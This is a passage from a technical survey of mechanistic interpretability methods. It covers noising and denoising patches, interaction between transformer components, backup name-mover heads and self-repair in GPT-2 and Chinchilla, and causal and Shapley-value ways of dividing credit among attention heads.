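The heads' effects were also close to additive. Across the five model sizes, the sum of the heads' separate effects differed from the effect of patching them all together by 0.7% to 11.3%. The total effect was also close to the sum of the direct and indirect effects, which surprised the researchers because the network is far from linear. They saw that this would follow if patching a head had the same effect under either pronoun, that is, if the interaction were zero. When they plotted these two effects against each other for every head and example, they got a line with a slope of 1.04 and a fair amount of scatter ($R^2 = 0.78$). They concluded that the heads work mostly independently.

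By contrast, the separate effects of the neurons in GPT-2 small added up to 4.0 on the sentences about professions, while patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues took this as evidence that neurons amplify one another.

Their choice of measure probably accounts for some of the gap. A ratio of two probabilities is $e$ raised to the power of the logit difference, so contributions that add up in logits multiply in the ratio. Suppose $M$ and its alternative route each add exactly 2 to a logit difference that starts at zero. In logits, the noising and denoising effects are both 2 and the interaction is zero. The ratio is 1 with neither contribution, 7.4 with one and 54.6 with both, so the denoising effect is 6.4, the noising effect is 47.2 and the interaction is 40.8. Whether components of the same network appear to interact therefore depends partly on the scale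 of measurement, and anyone reporting an interaction should state the scale.

### Why almost every component interacts

Vaidvanathan and colleagues asked how common interaction is in transformers and what determines its size. In their account, interaction is hard to avoid because the residual stream provides a bypass around every attention head. It carries the outputs of earlier layers and of other heads in the same layer to later layers without passing them through that head. The stream also bypasses each MLP block, which adds its output to it.

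Patching changes the head's output but not the bypass. In a noising run, the later layers therefore receive a corrupted contribution from one head and clean contributions from everything else. This mixture matters because those layers do more than add up their inputs. They rescale the residual stream, multiply queries by keys and apply nonlinear functions, so the effect of one contribution depends on the others.

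Let $\delta_M$ be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, $\delta_B$ the change in what the bypass carries, and $\Psi$ the function that turns the stream at that point into the output measure. If $z'$ is the stream's value on the corrupted input, the interaction is

$$\big[\Psi(z' + \delta_M + \delta_B) - \Psi(z' + \delta_B)\big] - \big[\Psi(z' + \delta_M) - \Psi(z')\big]$$

The first bracket is the noising effect and the second is the denoising effect. If $\Psi$ is a straight line, the brackets are equal. If $\Psi(z) = z^2$, with $z$ a single number, the expression comes to $2\,\delta_M\,\delta_B$, which is the product of the two changes and the curvature. Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved the general version:

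$$|\text{interaction}| \;\le\; \|\delta_M\| \cdot \|\delta_B\| \cdot \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

The last factor is the greatest curvature of $\Psi$ in the region spanned by the four runs. The interaction is zero if the change of input leaves either the component or the bypass unaffected, or if their effects add.

A close pair of inputs should therefore produce little interaction. If both changes shrink by half, the component's own effect also shrinks by roughly half, but the interaction shrinks to about a quarter. Heimersheim and Nanda had similarly advised using narrow contrasts, which make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive. This helps because denoising often finds too little and noising often finds too much.

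To test this, Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked all the attention heads in several models by each score and compared the rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the two scores put the heads in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where only one word changes, the correlation was 0.996. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence only swapped the two names, and 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names.

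The greater-than task gave a similar correlation, 0.513. In this task, the model continues a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, and the corrupted version changes the first year's ending to 01. The two rankings agreed much less in some larger models. GPT-2 medium had a correlation of only 0.15 on IOI, and GPT-2 XL had one of 0.10 on the greater-than task. In these cases, the list of most important heads depends heavily on whether the researcher noised or denoised.

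The bound may also explain why Vig and colleagues found so little interaction among heads. Changing "she" to "he" alters a single word, so the activations and the bypass both change only slightly. Their measure probably also kept the interaction small, because it is a ratio, and a ratio that changes so little is almost linear. The total effect on those sentences was only 0.25 in GPT-2 small, compared with 112 on the sentences about professions. If so, the additivity results from the contrast they chose and isn't evidence that heads work independently in general.

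The newer comparison doesn't fit this explanation neatly. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation for the gender bias task was only 0.603, much lower than for subject-verb agreement. Most heads have almost no effect on gender bias, and small differences can easily change the ranking of near-zero scores, which may partly explain the low correlation.

Interaction is also mostly absent from models made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a written program into a transformer's weights. Researchers often use these models to check whether their methods recover a known circuit. In 99 of 129 such programs, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction for any component on any pair of inputs. Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the effects of a component and its bypass usually add. A method can therefore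 do well on these models without being tested on the interaction that occurs in trained ones.

### The IOI heads scored both ways

Vaidvanathan and colleagues used the published roles of the IOI heads to check whether the interaction reflects what a head does. They scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of sentences, with three unrelated names in each corrupted sentence. The table gives the results for some of the heads in logit difference, with each head's rank out of 144 in brackets.

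| Head | Class | Denoising | Interaction | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | −2.281 | 0.294 (12) |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −1.558 | −0.473 (142) |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 (3) | −0.443 | 0.378 (10) |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.236 | 1.214 (1) |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.062 | 1.082 (2) |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 | 0.544 (5) |
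| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 | 0.451 (7) |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | 0.365 | −1.249 (144) |

Head 9.9 has the largest denoising effect in the network. Writing its clean output into a run on a sentence about three other people raises the logit difference by 2.575. Corrupting the same head in a clean run lowers it by only 0.294, because the interaction cancels nearly all of the head's effect. This is close to the OR case, since corrupting the head makes little difference when everything else is clean.

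The scores for head 9.6, a name mover, differ even in sign. Noising the head, which means corrupting it in a clean run, improves the answer and so ranks it next to the negative name movers. Wang and colleagues found that patching the name movers lowers the logit difference, but their path patching held the other heads fixed. In an ordinary noising run, the outputs of later heads can change in response.

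The heads that detect the repeated name show the reverse pattern. The duplicate token, induction and previous token heads have denoising effects close to zero or slightly negative, but all nine rank among the top 26 heads under noising. Denoising has little effect because the corrupted sentence has no repeated name, so restoring one head adds a signal of repetition that is absent from the rest of the network's activations. The corrupted sentence also rarely mentions Mary or John, so even if the restored signal did redirect the name movers, they would usually have no "Mary" to copy. Denoising with this contrast could therefore hardly have found these heads, however important they are.

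The interaction's sign can't identify a head's role by itself. Head 10.7 has a positive interaction, like the induction heads, but it isn't half of an AND. It lowers the right answer's logit in both runs and does less damage in the clean one. Vaidvanathan and colleagues therefore read the interaction together with the denoising effect:

- A positive denoising effect with a negative interaction suggests a head that others can stand in for.
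- A denoising effect near zero with a positive interaction suggests a head that is useful only when others are working.
- A negative denoising effect with a positive interaction suggests a harmful head that the rest of the network partly holds back.

These patterns match the published classes fairly well, with exceptions among the backup heads. However, all the figures are averages, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the standard deviation of the denoising effect across sentence pairs was larger than the average effect. A head's average scores may therefore poorly describe what it does in any one sentence.

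### Why not remove the interaction?

Vaidvanathan and colleagues considered several ways to remove the interaction that can distort the noising effect, but each had a drawback. Using the denoising effect removes the interaction by definition, but then eight of the nine heads that detect the repeated name drop out of the top 26. Using a closer contrast, in which the two names are merely swapped, makes the interaction small. But even noising would then leave all four induction heads out of the top 26, including head 5.5, which ranks second with the three-name contrast. Only an exhaustive search over combinations of components would be sure to account for every interaction, and that is infeasible for a large model.

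They recommend reporting the interaction as a result in its own right. In epidemiology, Ikram and VanderWeele (2015) made a similar argument in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, objecting to treating interaction as a statistical nuisance because it can correspond to a real process. In one of their simplified examples, acid reflux inflames the oesophagus, and the inflammation can lead to cancer. If the reflux stops, the inflammation heals and no cancer follows. The inflammation matters only while the reflux is present, so its whole effect is interaction. In another example, radiation damages the gonads and causes infertility. The damage is permanent and has its effect even after the exposure ends, so no interaction is involved. Removing interaction from the analysis would make inflammation appear to play no part in the cancer, and would hide the difference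 between reversible and irreversible damage.

Following this advice takes little extra compute. The unpatched clean and corrupted runs can be reused for every component, so measuring the interaction takes one extra patched run per component and pair of inputs. If the two scores agree, the component's effect is about the same whether the rest of the network is clean or corrupted. If they differ, a claim about the component has to include which state the rest of the network was in. For example, finding that head 9.9 raises the logit difference by 2.6 when the other heads are corrupted doesn't justify saying that the head accounts for 2.6 of the logit difference.

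Vaidvanathan and colleagues suggest that the interaction lets researchers recognize when they can trust their conclusions without searching over combinations, which seems too hopeful. Suppose the output is 1 whenever at least two of three components are 1, and all three are 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting one component in the clean run leaves two at 1, so the output stays at 1. Restoring one in the corrupted run leaves two at 0, so the output stays at 0. Every component therefore has a noising effect, a denoising effect and an interaction of zero, although the output depends only on these three components. The effects are zero because both are measured with the rest of the network entirely clean or entirely corrupted, and a component here changes the output only when the other two differ.

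## Testing components together: backup, redundancy and cooperation

When an output needs any two of three components, each scores zero if corrupted alone, but corrupting two of them in the same clean run takes the output from 1 to 0. Researchers can find such components only by intervening on a group, and they then have to work out what the group's effect implies about its members.

### The group formula

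Let $E(C)$ be the noising effect of a group $C$: the fall in the output measure when every component in the group gets its corrupted value in the same clean run. For two components,

$$E(A,B) = E(A) + E(B) + I(A,B)$$

The last term, the cross-interaction, is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects don't predict. Moving $E(A)$ to the other side gives a second way to read it:

$$E(A,B) - E(A) = E(B) + I(A,B)$$

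The left side is the extra damage from ablating $B$ after $A$ has been ablated. The cross-interaction is therefore also the amount by which ablating $A$ changes $B$'s effect.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues proved the version for groups of any size:

$$E(C) = \sum_{M \in C} E(M) \;+ \sum_{T \subseteq C,\; |T| \ge 2} I(T)$$

Each $I(T)$ is the joint effect of $T$ minus the single effects and the interactions of all smaller groups inside it. In the two-of-three example, the single effects are 0 and each pair has a joint effect of 1, so each pair's interaction is 1. The joint effect of all three is also 1, so the interaction of the triple is 1 − 3 = −2. The −2 corrects for counting the same loss three times and doesn't mean that any mechanism works against the answer.

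The formula holds for any network because it has one term for every group of components, but the number of terms makes it impractical to compute in full for large sets. A set of $n$ components has $2^n - 1$ non-empty groups, and each needs its own ablation, so three components need 7 ablations and the 26 heads of the IOI circuit need about 67 million. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Studies that go beyond pairs usually test only a few groups. For example, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) ran all seven ablations for eight triples of features in a model trained on single-cell data.

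### What the sign means

Interactions between the early MLP blocks of GPT-2 small can be positive or negative. On the greater-than task, Vaidvanathan and colleagues measured the average logit of the correct year endings minus that of the wrong ones. Ablating block 1 lowered this difference by 0.374 and ablating block 2 lowered it by 0.517, a total of 0.891. Ablating both together lowered it by 1.107, so the cross-interaction is +0.216. Each block matters more when the other is missing because their functions partly overlap.

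Blocks 0 and 2, by contrast, have a cross-interaction of −0.391. Block 2 relies on what block 0 writes, so removing block 2 does less damage once block 0 has been removed. The interaction is also negative in all 36 pairs of one IOI S-inhibition head and one head that detects the repeated name, as expected if the S-inhibition heads pass on what the others detect.

A positive sign doesn't always indicate backup. Ablating the S-inhibition head 8.6 lowers the logit difference by 1.21, and ablating the negative name mover 10.7 raises it by 1.25. If these effects added, they would nearly cancel, but ablating both heads lowers the logit difference by about 0.60. This happens because head 10.7 reduces the logit difference only about half as much when head 8.6 is missing, not because either head can do the other's job.

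| Single effects | Joint effect | Likely relation |
|---|---|---|
| Both small | Larger than the sum | Either component can supply what the other does |
| Both large | Smaller than the sum | One depends on the other, or the output needs both |
| Any | Equal to the sum | The contributions are separate |
| One component is harmful | Larger than the sum | The harm depends on the other component |

Researchers don't agree on what to call these patterns. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied a transformer that classifies jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in physics experiments. Zeroing two first-layer heads separately worsened performance by a total of 2.244, while zeroing both at once worsened it by only 0.732. The paper calls the pair redundant, partly because the heads are similar. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation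 Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* also uses "redundancy" for joint effects smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

In that usage, "redundant" means that the damage overlaps rather than that one head stands in for the other, since losing only one head would then do little harm. In the jet classifier, the two single effects average 1.122, so losing at least one of the heads did more harm than losing both. Perhaps the remaining head causes errors in later layers when left on its own. To interpret a claim that two components are redundant, readers need to know whether the joint effect was above or below the sum.

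A pair may also overlap in one respect and cooperate in another, which a single score can hide. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) therefore gives each pair separate scores for synergy and redundancy. Among the 45 pairs in a ten-head version of the IOI circuit, an induction head paired with an S-inhibition head had the most synergy (0.383, with redundancy of 0.003). A duplicate token head paired with an induction head had the most redundancy (0.226, with no synergy). These results fit the heads' published roles well, since the induction heads feed into the S-inhibition heads, while the duplicate token heads and induction heads provide two routes to the same signal.

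### The discovery of the backup name movers

Wang and colleagues noticed that every class in their circuit contained several heads with the same function. To check whether they had missed any, they knocked out all three name movers at once. To their surprise, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then repeated the path patching in the damaged network to see which heads now wrote the answer. Heads that had barely raised the logit difference before were now the main contributors. The researchers excluded those that already belonged to another class and kept the eight whose effect exceeded 2%, a choice they describe as arbitrary. They called these heads backup name movers.

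The eight heads behave differently from one another in the intact network. Four resemble name movers, two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, one mostly copies the first "John", and one attends to the second "John" and lowers its logit. After the knockout, both negative name movers did less harm, and one of them, head 10.7, began to help.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, found the same pattern on their own sentences. Removing the three name movers lowered a logit difference of 2.57 by 0.28, or about 11%. Also removing all eight backups brought the total damage to 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects.

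### Backup or parallel contribution

A head that writes "Mary" after the name movers are removed may also have been writing it before. To tell a backup from a head that contributes in parallel, one has to measure the head's effect both with the name movers working and without them. A parallel contributor has the same effect in both cases, while a backup's effect is larger without the name movers. Vaidvanathan and colleagues ran this test on all eight heads. The last column gives each head's cross-interaction with the three name movers as a group, which is added to the head's effect with the name movers working to get its effect without them.

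| Head | Behaviour in the intact network | Effect with name movers | Effect without them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 10.1 | Like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 | +0.02 |
| 9.0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 | +0.01 |
| 10.6 | Like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 | +0.10 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.31 | +0.26 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.11 | +0.07 |
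| 11.2 | Copies the first "John" | −0.36 | 0.24 | +0.60 |
| 9.7 | Lowers the logit of the second "John" | 0.34 | 0.36 | +0.03 |

Three of the four heads that look most like name movers have about the same effect whether or not the name movers are removed, so by this test they contribute in parallel. Most of the heads that compensate for the removal behave less like name movers to begin with. Head 10.2's effect grows sixfold, and head 11.2 switches from hurting the answer to helping it.

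These results don't quite contradict the original discovery, because Wang and colleagues used path patching, which leaves out the responses of later heads, while the effects in the table include those responses. A head could write more of "Mary" after the knockout, yet its total effect could stay the same if later heads offset the increase.

The table also shows the limits of scoring each head against the rest of the network as a whole. Heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 have negative interactions with the rest of the network, which suggests that other heads can stand in for them. The scores don't identify those other heads, which are not the name movers.

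The largest change is in a head outside the backup class, the negative name mover 10.7. Its effect goes from −1.25 to +0.27, a change of about 1.5, while the changes in the eight backup heads add up to about 1.06. These changes don't add up to the total repair, because the effects of different heads overlap. But they suggest that the logit difference persists at least partly because head 10.7 stops reducing it.

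### Searching for backups

Testing a head twice also gives a cheap way to search for backups. Suppose a researcher already knows a set $S$ of main components. Gong and colleagues showed that the change in a candidate $u$'s effect when $S$ is removed equals the sum of every interaction that links $u$ to members of $S$:

$$E(S \cup \{u\}) - E(S) - E(u) = \sum_{\emptyset \ne R \subseteq S} I(R \cup \{u\})$$

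Two ablations per candidate therefore capture interactions of every order without the need to separate them. The researchers also proved that the second measurement is sometimes necessary, because a completely dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and ablation effects in the intact network. In that case, no score built from those quantities can distinguish them.

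They removed the name movers and ranked the other 141 heads by how much the size of each head's effect on the whole output distribution grew. A randomly chosen backup head outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact network. As a control, they searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that did similar damage to the name movers at similar depth, and removed the 16 best matches instead. Backup heads then outranked other heads only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. So the ranking depends on which heads are removed and doesn't just pick out heads that react to any damage.

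However, Wang and colleagues drew up the target list using an arbitrary cut-off and a direct-effect measurement. A simpler score, the change in each head's direct contribution to the logit difference, did even better at 97%, as expected, since it closely follows the way they chose the list. The method also needs $S$ as an input, so it can't find a group of mutual backups if none of its members has been identified.

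Controls are harder to arrange for large groups of components. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) compared ablating a large community of connected heads with ablating equally many heads from the same layers. In Pythia-2.8B, some layers had too few heads outside the community, so 222 of the 443 control heads came from the community itself. Because of this overlap, the comparison can't cleanly show what is special about the community.

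### What the heads outside the circuit do

The group formula works for large sets as well as for pairs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues divided the heads of GPT-2 small into the 26 in the IOI circuit and the 118 outside it, and replaced their outputs with those from a sentence about three other people:

| Heads ablated | Fall in logit difference |
|---|---|
| The 26 in the circuit | 4.75 |
| The 118 outside it | 1.44 |
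| All 144 | 3.68 |

The cross-interaction is 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or −2.52 when calculated from the unrounded values. Ablating every head does less damage than ablating the circuit alone, and this was true for 860 of the 1,000 sentence pairs.

Only attention heads move information between positions, so when all 144 are replaced, nothing about Mary or John reaches the final "to" and the network favours neither name. Its preference for "Mary" has then fallen by 3.68, to zero. Ablating only the circuit causes a drop about 1.07 larger, so the network must now favour "John". The 118 heads outside the circuit must produce this preference, because they are the only ones still processing the original sentence.

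So the same heads help by 1.44 when the circuit is working and hurt by about 1.08 when it isn't. Perhaps some of them copy whatever name they attend to and, without the circuit to direct them, copy the name that appears twice. Whatever the reason, whether heads outside a circuit help or hurt can depend on whether the circuit is working. The figure of 4.75 also can't be the circuit's share of the behaviour, because it is 129% of the total.

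### The Hydra effect

The backup heads might have been peculiar to one small model and one task. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played. They ablated one whole attention layer or MLP block at a time, replacing its output with its output from other prompts.

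The researchers compared two measurements of each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers run on the changed input. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. The researchers had expected it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the layer's direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

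They found two responses that compensated for the ablation. In some cases, a later attention layer contributed more than before. When they ablated attention layer 18 on one prompt, for example, layer 20 took over much of its role. They named this the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grew new heads. The other response came from late MLP blocks, which normally lower the logit of the top answer. These blocks lowered it less when an attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated.

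Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers. Their balance shifted with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of the response came from the MLP blocks. The compensation was also most predictable at that layer, where a linear fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance.

A toy model shows why an ablation can't distinguish these two responses. Let a component copy the input, $x = u$, and let the output be $y = x + f(x, u)$. If $f = -x$, a later part erases whatever the component writes, and $y$ is always 0. If $f$ is 0 when $x = u$ and $u$ otherwise, a later part replaces the component when it is ablated, and $y$ is $u$ with or without the ablation. Setting $x$ to 0 leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, although the value the component normally writes reaches the output only in the second.

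Wang and colleagues had guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step and so favors networks that still work when parts are missing. But McGrath and colleagues found the effect in Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained without any dropout. This shows that dropout isn't necessary for the effect, though McGrath and colleagues go further and say it disproves the dropout hypothesis. Dropout may still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. Testing that would require comparing two models that differ only in whether they were trained with dropout.

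They conjecture that training may occasionally damage a component by accident, which would encourage robustness in the same way as dropout. Otherwise it is puzzling that a network would devote parameters to surviving a kind of damage that never occurs in use.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

Ablating a whole layer is drastic, and factual prompts are a narrow sample. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in several families of models, using up to a million tokens of ordinary training text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's own direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

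Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the repair exceeded the ablated head's original contribution, so ablating a useful head improved the prediction. The researchers examined several mechanisms and concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

One of these involves no backup at all. Before the unembedding, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a factor $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream usually makes the stream shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller factor $S'$ and amplifies everything that remains:

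$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and the rescaling factor $S/S'$ is 1.02. Removing the head leaves 14.5, which the rescaling raises to 14.79, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The rescaling has offset more than half the loss, though no component has changed its behaviour. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, but they treat this as a rough indication because a few extreme cases can distort such percentages.

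The MLP response that McGrath and colleagues found depended heavily on a few neurons. Suppose a head adds $x$ to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting $0.7x$. Removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only $0.3x$. In Llama-7B, the most active such neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons that did this varied with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important for more than 16% of tokens.

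Attention heads can do the same thing. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the negative name movers. When earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers that token's logit. This behavior, called copy suppression, accounted for 76.9% of the head's impact. Ablating the name movers, which predict "Mary", leaves less of a prediction to suppress, which fits the large change in head 10.7 after that ablation. The head may even start to help the model predict "Mary", because it now suppresses "John" instead. Copy suppression explained 39% of self-repair in the narrow task tested.

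Rushing and Nanda suggest more broadly that the stream holds a draft of the answer, which each layer revises. Many heads could then do the same job, and the first to do it would signal that it was done. Removing that head would also remove the signal, so a later head would do the job. In support, they found that the backup name movers also move names in ordinary text without any ablation, and begin to do so on IOI sentences when given the stream that the name movers normally read. But the model doesn't seem to compensate for the loss of previous token heads or induction heads, so the explanation applies to some tasks at most.

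### Do backups switch on?

"Backup" suggests a component that waits until it is needed. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that this picture comes from testing only two states, the component present and the component removed. Suppose a later component's contribution depends on the strength $\lambda$ of the signal from an earlier one, where $\lambda = 1$ in the intact network:

$$E(\lambda) = 0.3 - 0.3\lambda$$

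The later component contributes 0 in the intact network, 0.15 when the signal is at half strength, and 0.3 when the signal is gone. Its contribution has two parts that are always active, one supporting the answer and one opposing the incoming signal, and they happen to cancel in the intact network. The first and last measurements alone would make it look like a dormant backup that switches on, but such a backup would stay at 0 until the signal dropped below some threshold.

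The researchers tested this in four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, which had to judge whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons gradually and measured the response in 81 later neurons and directions. In 68 of them, the response rose or fell reliably with the signal, and lines fitted at three signal strengths predicted the response at strengths in between. Of these, 52 opposed the signal and 16 reinforced it. In the IOI circuit, the responses of seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach also fitted a line, and all seven heads opposed the signal.

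This is good evidence that much self-repair is the release of existing opposition, but weaker evidence that all of it is. The researchers chose the 81 candidates because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the lines hold only within the range of natural activations. They also found that renormalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response. That is far below the estimate for ordinary text, but the two figures are not directly comparable. The researchers measured each component's contribution within the altered network, and a shift common to both runs cancels out in that comparison.

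*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) provides evidence of more than one mechanism. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, copy suppression faded almost to nothing, as expected from released opposition, while the contribution of backup heads grew. The researchers then left the retrieval heads in place and cut only their direct input to selected later heads. The copy-suppression heads again did less to lower the answer, but the backup heads' contribution stayed about the same or fell slightly. The backup heads were therefore responding to something other than the loss of that direct input.

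### Overdetermination and preemption

Most ablation experiments test whether the output would change without the component. David Lewis based a philosophical theory of causation on the same kind of counterfactual question in 1973. He defined an event E as causally dependent on an event C if E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers adopted this theory without paying enough attention to its known problems.

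In the standard counterexample, two children, Suzy and Billy, throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit at once and either would have been enough to break it, neither throw passes the test, even though together they broke the bottle. Philosophers call this overdetermination. If Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, her throw preempts Billy's. It caused the break but still fails the test, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle if she hadn't thrown. Lewis himself held that dependence is sufficient for causation but not necessary.

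Mueller classes backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and says that simple ablation would find the preempting component but miss the backup. This is true only if the backup is imperfect, since with a perfect backup, ablating either component alone would leave the output unchanged. In the IOI circuit, ablating name mover 9.9 has a detectable effect only because the rest of the network doesn't quite make up for its loss.

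The computer scientist Joseph Halpern offers a better test for such cases, and McGrath and colleagues suggest applying his work to self-repair. Under Halpern's definition of an actual cause, we can remove the candidate while holding other facts as they really were. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fixed and take away Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw is a cause. In a network, the equivalent is to ablate the name movers while freezing later heads at their values from the clean run. Path patching does roughly this, which helps explain why it revealed the name movers before anyone knew about the backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and also froze the heads they had identified as backups, the logit difference fell sharply.

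Freezing doesn't help when both rocks hit at once, because Billy's hit is then one of the facts held fixed. Under Halpern's definition, the two throws together are the cause and each is only part of it. With preemption, a researcher can remove a known component and search again, but with overdetermination there may be no known component to remove. Mueller recommends adding activations as well as removing them, which amounts to denoising as well as noising. Even using both methods misses the components in the two-of-three example.

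It is less clear how often language models are overdetermined in this strict sense. In 2024 Mueller knew of no confirmed case, and noted that causes in networks more often add up, so each has a measurable effect. The overlapping MLP blocks in the greater-than task are only a partial case, since ablating either one alone does some damage and the later block may be responding to the loss of the earlier one. But partial redundancy is enough to cause errors, because researchers usually keep only components whose effects exceed some threshold. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the threshold will systematically leave out the kinds stored more redundantly.

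Under Halpern's definition, every pair of components in the two-of-three example is a cause, so every component is part of a cause. The definition identifies the groups that matter, but doesn't assign each member a share of the credit.

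## Dividing credit among components that act jointly

Halpern's definition can show that any two of three components caused an output, but a researcher who wants to compare components needs a number for each one. Economists face the same problem when people have to divide what they earned together. One standard solution is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. Researchers have since used it to score neurons, attention heads and larger parts of language models.

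### The Shapley value

Let $V(S)$ be the output measure when the components in the set $S$ work normally and all the others are ablated. Start with every component ablated and restore them one at a time. A component's marginal contribution is the change in the output when it comes back. That change depends on which components are already working, so the Shapley value averages it over every possible order:

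$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{R} \big[\, V(S_i(R) \cup \{i\}) - V(S_i(R)) \,\big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of components, $R$ runs over all $n!$ orders, and $S_i(R)$ is the set of components restored before $i$.

The argument for this formula is that no other rule satisfies four conditions, or axioms, which Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, list as follows:

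- Efficiency: the shares add up to the total, which is the output with every component working minus the output with none.
- Symmetry: two components that contribute equally to every group get equal shares.
- Dummy player: a component that adds nothing to any group gets zero.
- Additivity: if the output measure is the sum of two others, each component's share is the sum of its shares under those two.

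Additivity is convenient in practice, because it lets a researcher compute shares one prompt at a time and average them.

With two components there are only two orders. The table applies the formula to the OR and AND cases, and to an output that is the average of $A$ and $B$.

| Output | $A$ restored first | $B$ restored first | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ OR $B$ | $A$ adds 1, $B$ adds 0 | $B$ adds 1, $A$ adds 0 | ½ and ½ |
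| $A$ AND $B$ | $A$ adds 0, $B$ adds 1 | $B$ adds 0, $A$ adds 1 | ½ and ½ |
| $(A+B)/2$ | Each adds ½ | Each adds ½ | ½ and ½ |

The components receive the same shares in all three cases, although either is enough in the first (OR), both are necessary in the second (AND), and they work separately in the third. With two components, each one's share is the average of its denoising and noising effects, which equals its denoising effect plus half the interaction. This averaging hides the difference in interaction, which is −1 for OR and +1 for AND.

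For larger groups, a component's share is its own noising effect plus an equal part of every interaction it belongs to: half of each pair's, a third of each triple's, and so on. In the two-of-three example, each component has a noising effect of 0 and belongs to two pairs, each with an interaction of 1, and one triple with an interaction of −2, so its share is 0 + ½ + ½ − ⅔ = ⅓. This improves on single ablations, which give all three components zero. But each component would also get ⅓ if any one of them were enough, or if all three were necessary.

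A small share can also belong to components with large effects. Treat the 26 heads of the IOI circuit as one component and the other 118 heads of GPT-2 small as a second. From the ablations by Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the shares of the total of 3.68 work out as

$$\phi_{\text{circuit}} = \frac{2.24 + 4.75}{2} \approx 3.50, \qquad \phi_{\text{others}} = \frac{-1.08 + 1.44}{2} = 0.18$$

The other heads get 5% of the credit because their harmful effect when the circuit is ablated nearly cancels their helpful effect when it is working. This makes them seem almost inactive.

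### From lesion studies to language models

Neuroscientists took up the method early, because damage to a single part of a nervous system often has little visible effect. In *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004) introduced multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, which computes each part's share of the credit from experiments that disable several parts at once. They applied it to a model of the network that controls a lamprey's swimming, and to data from experiments that temporarily deactivated parts of cats' brains by cooling.

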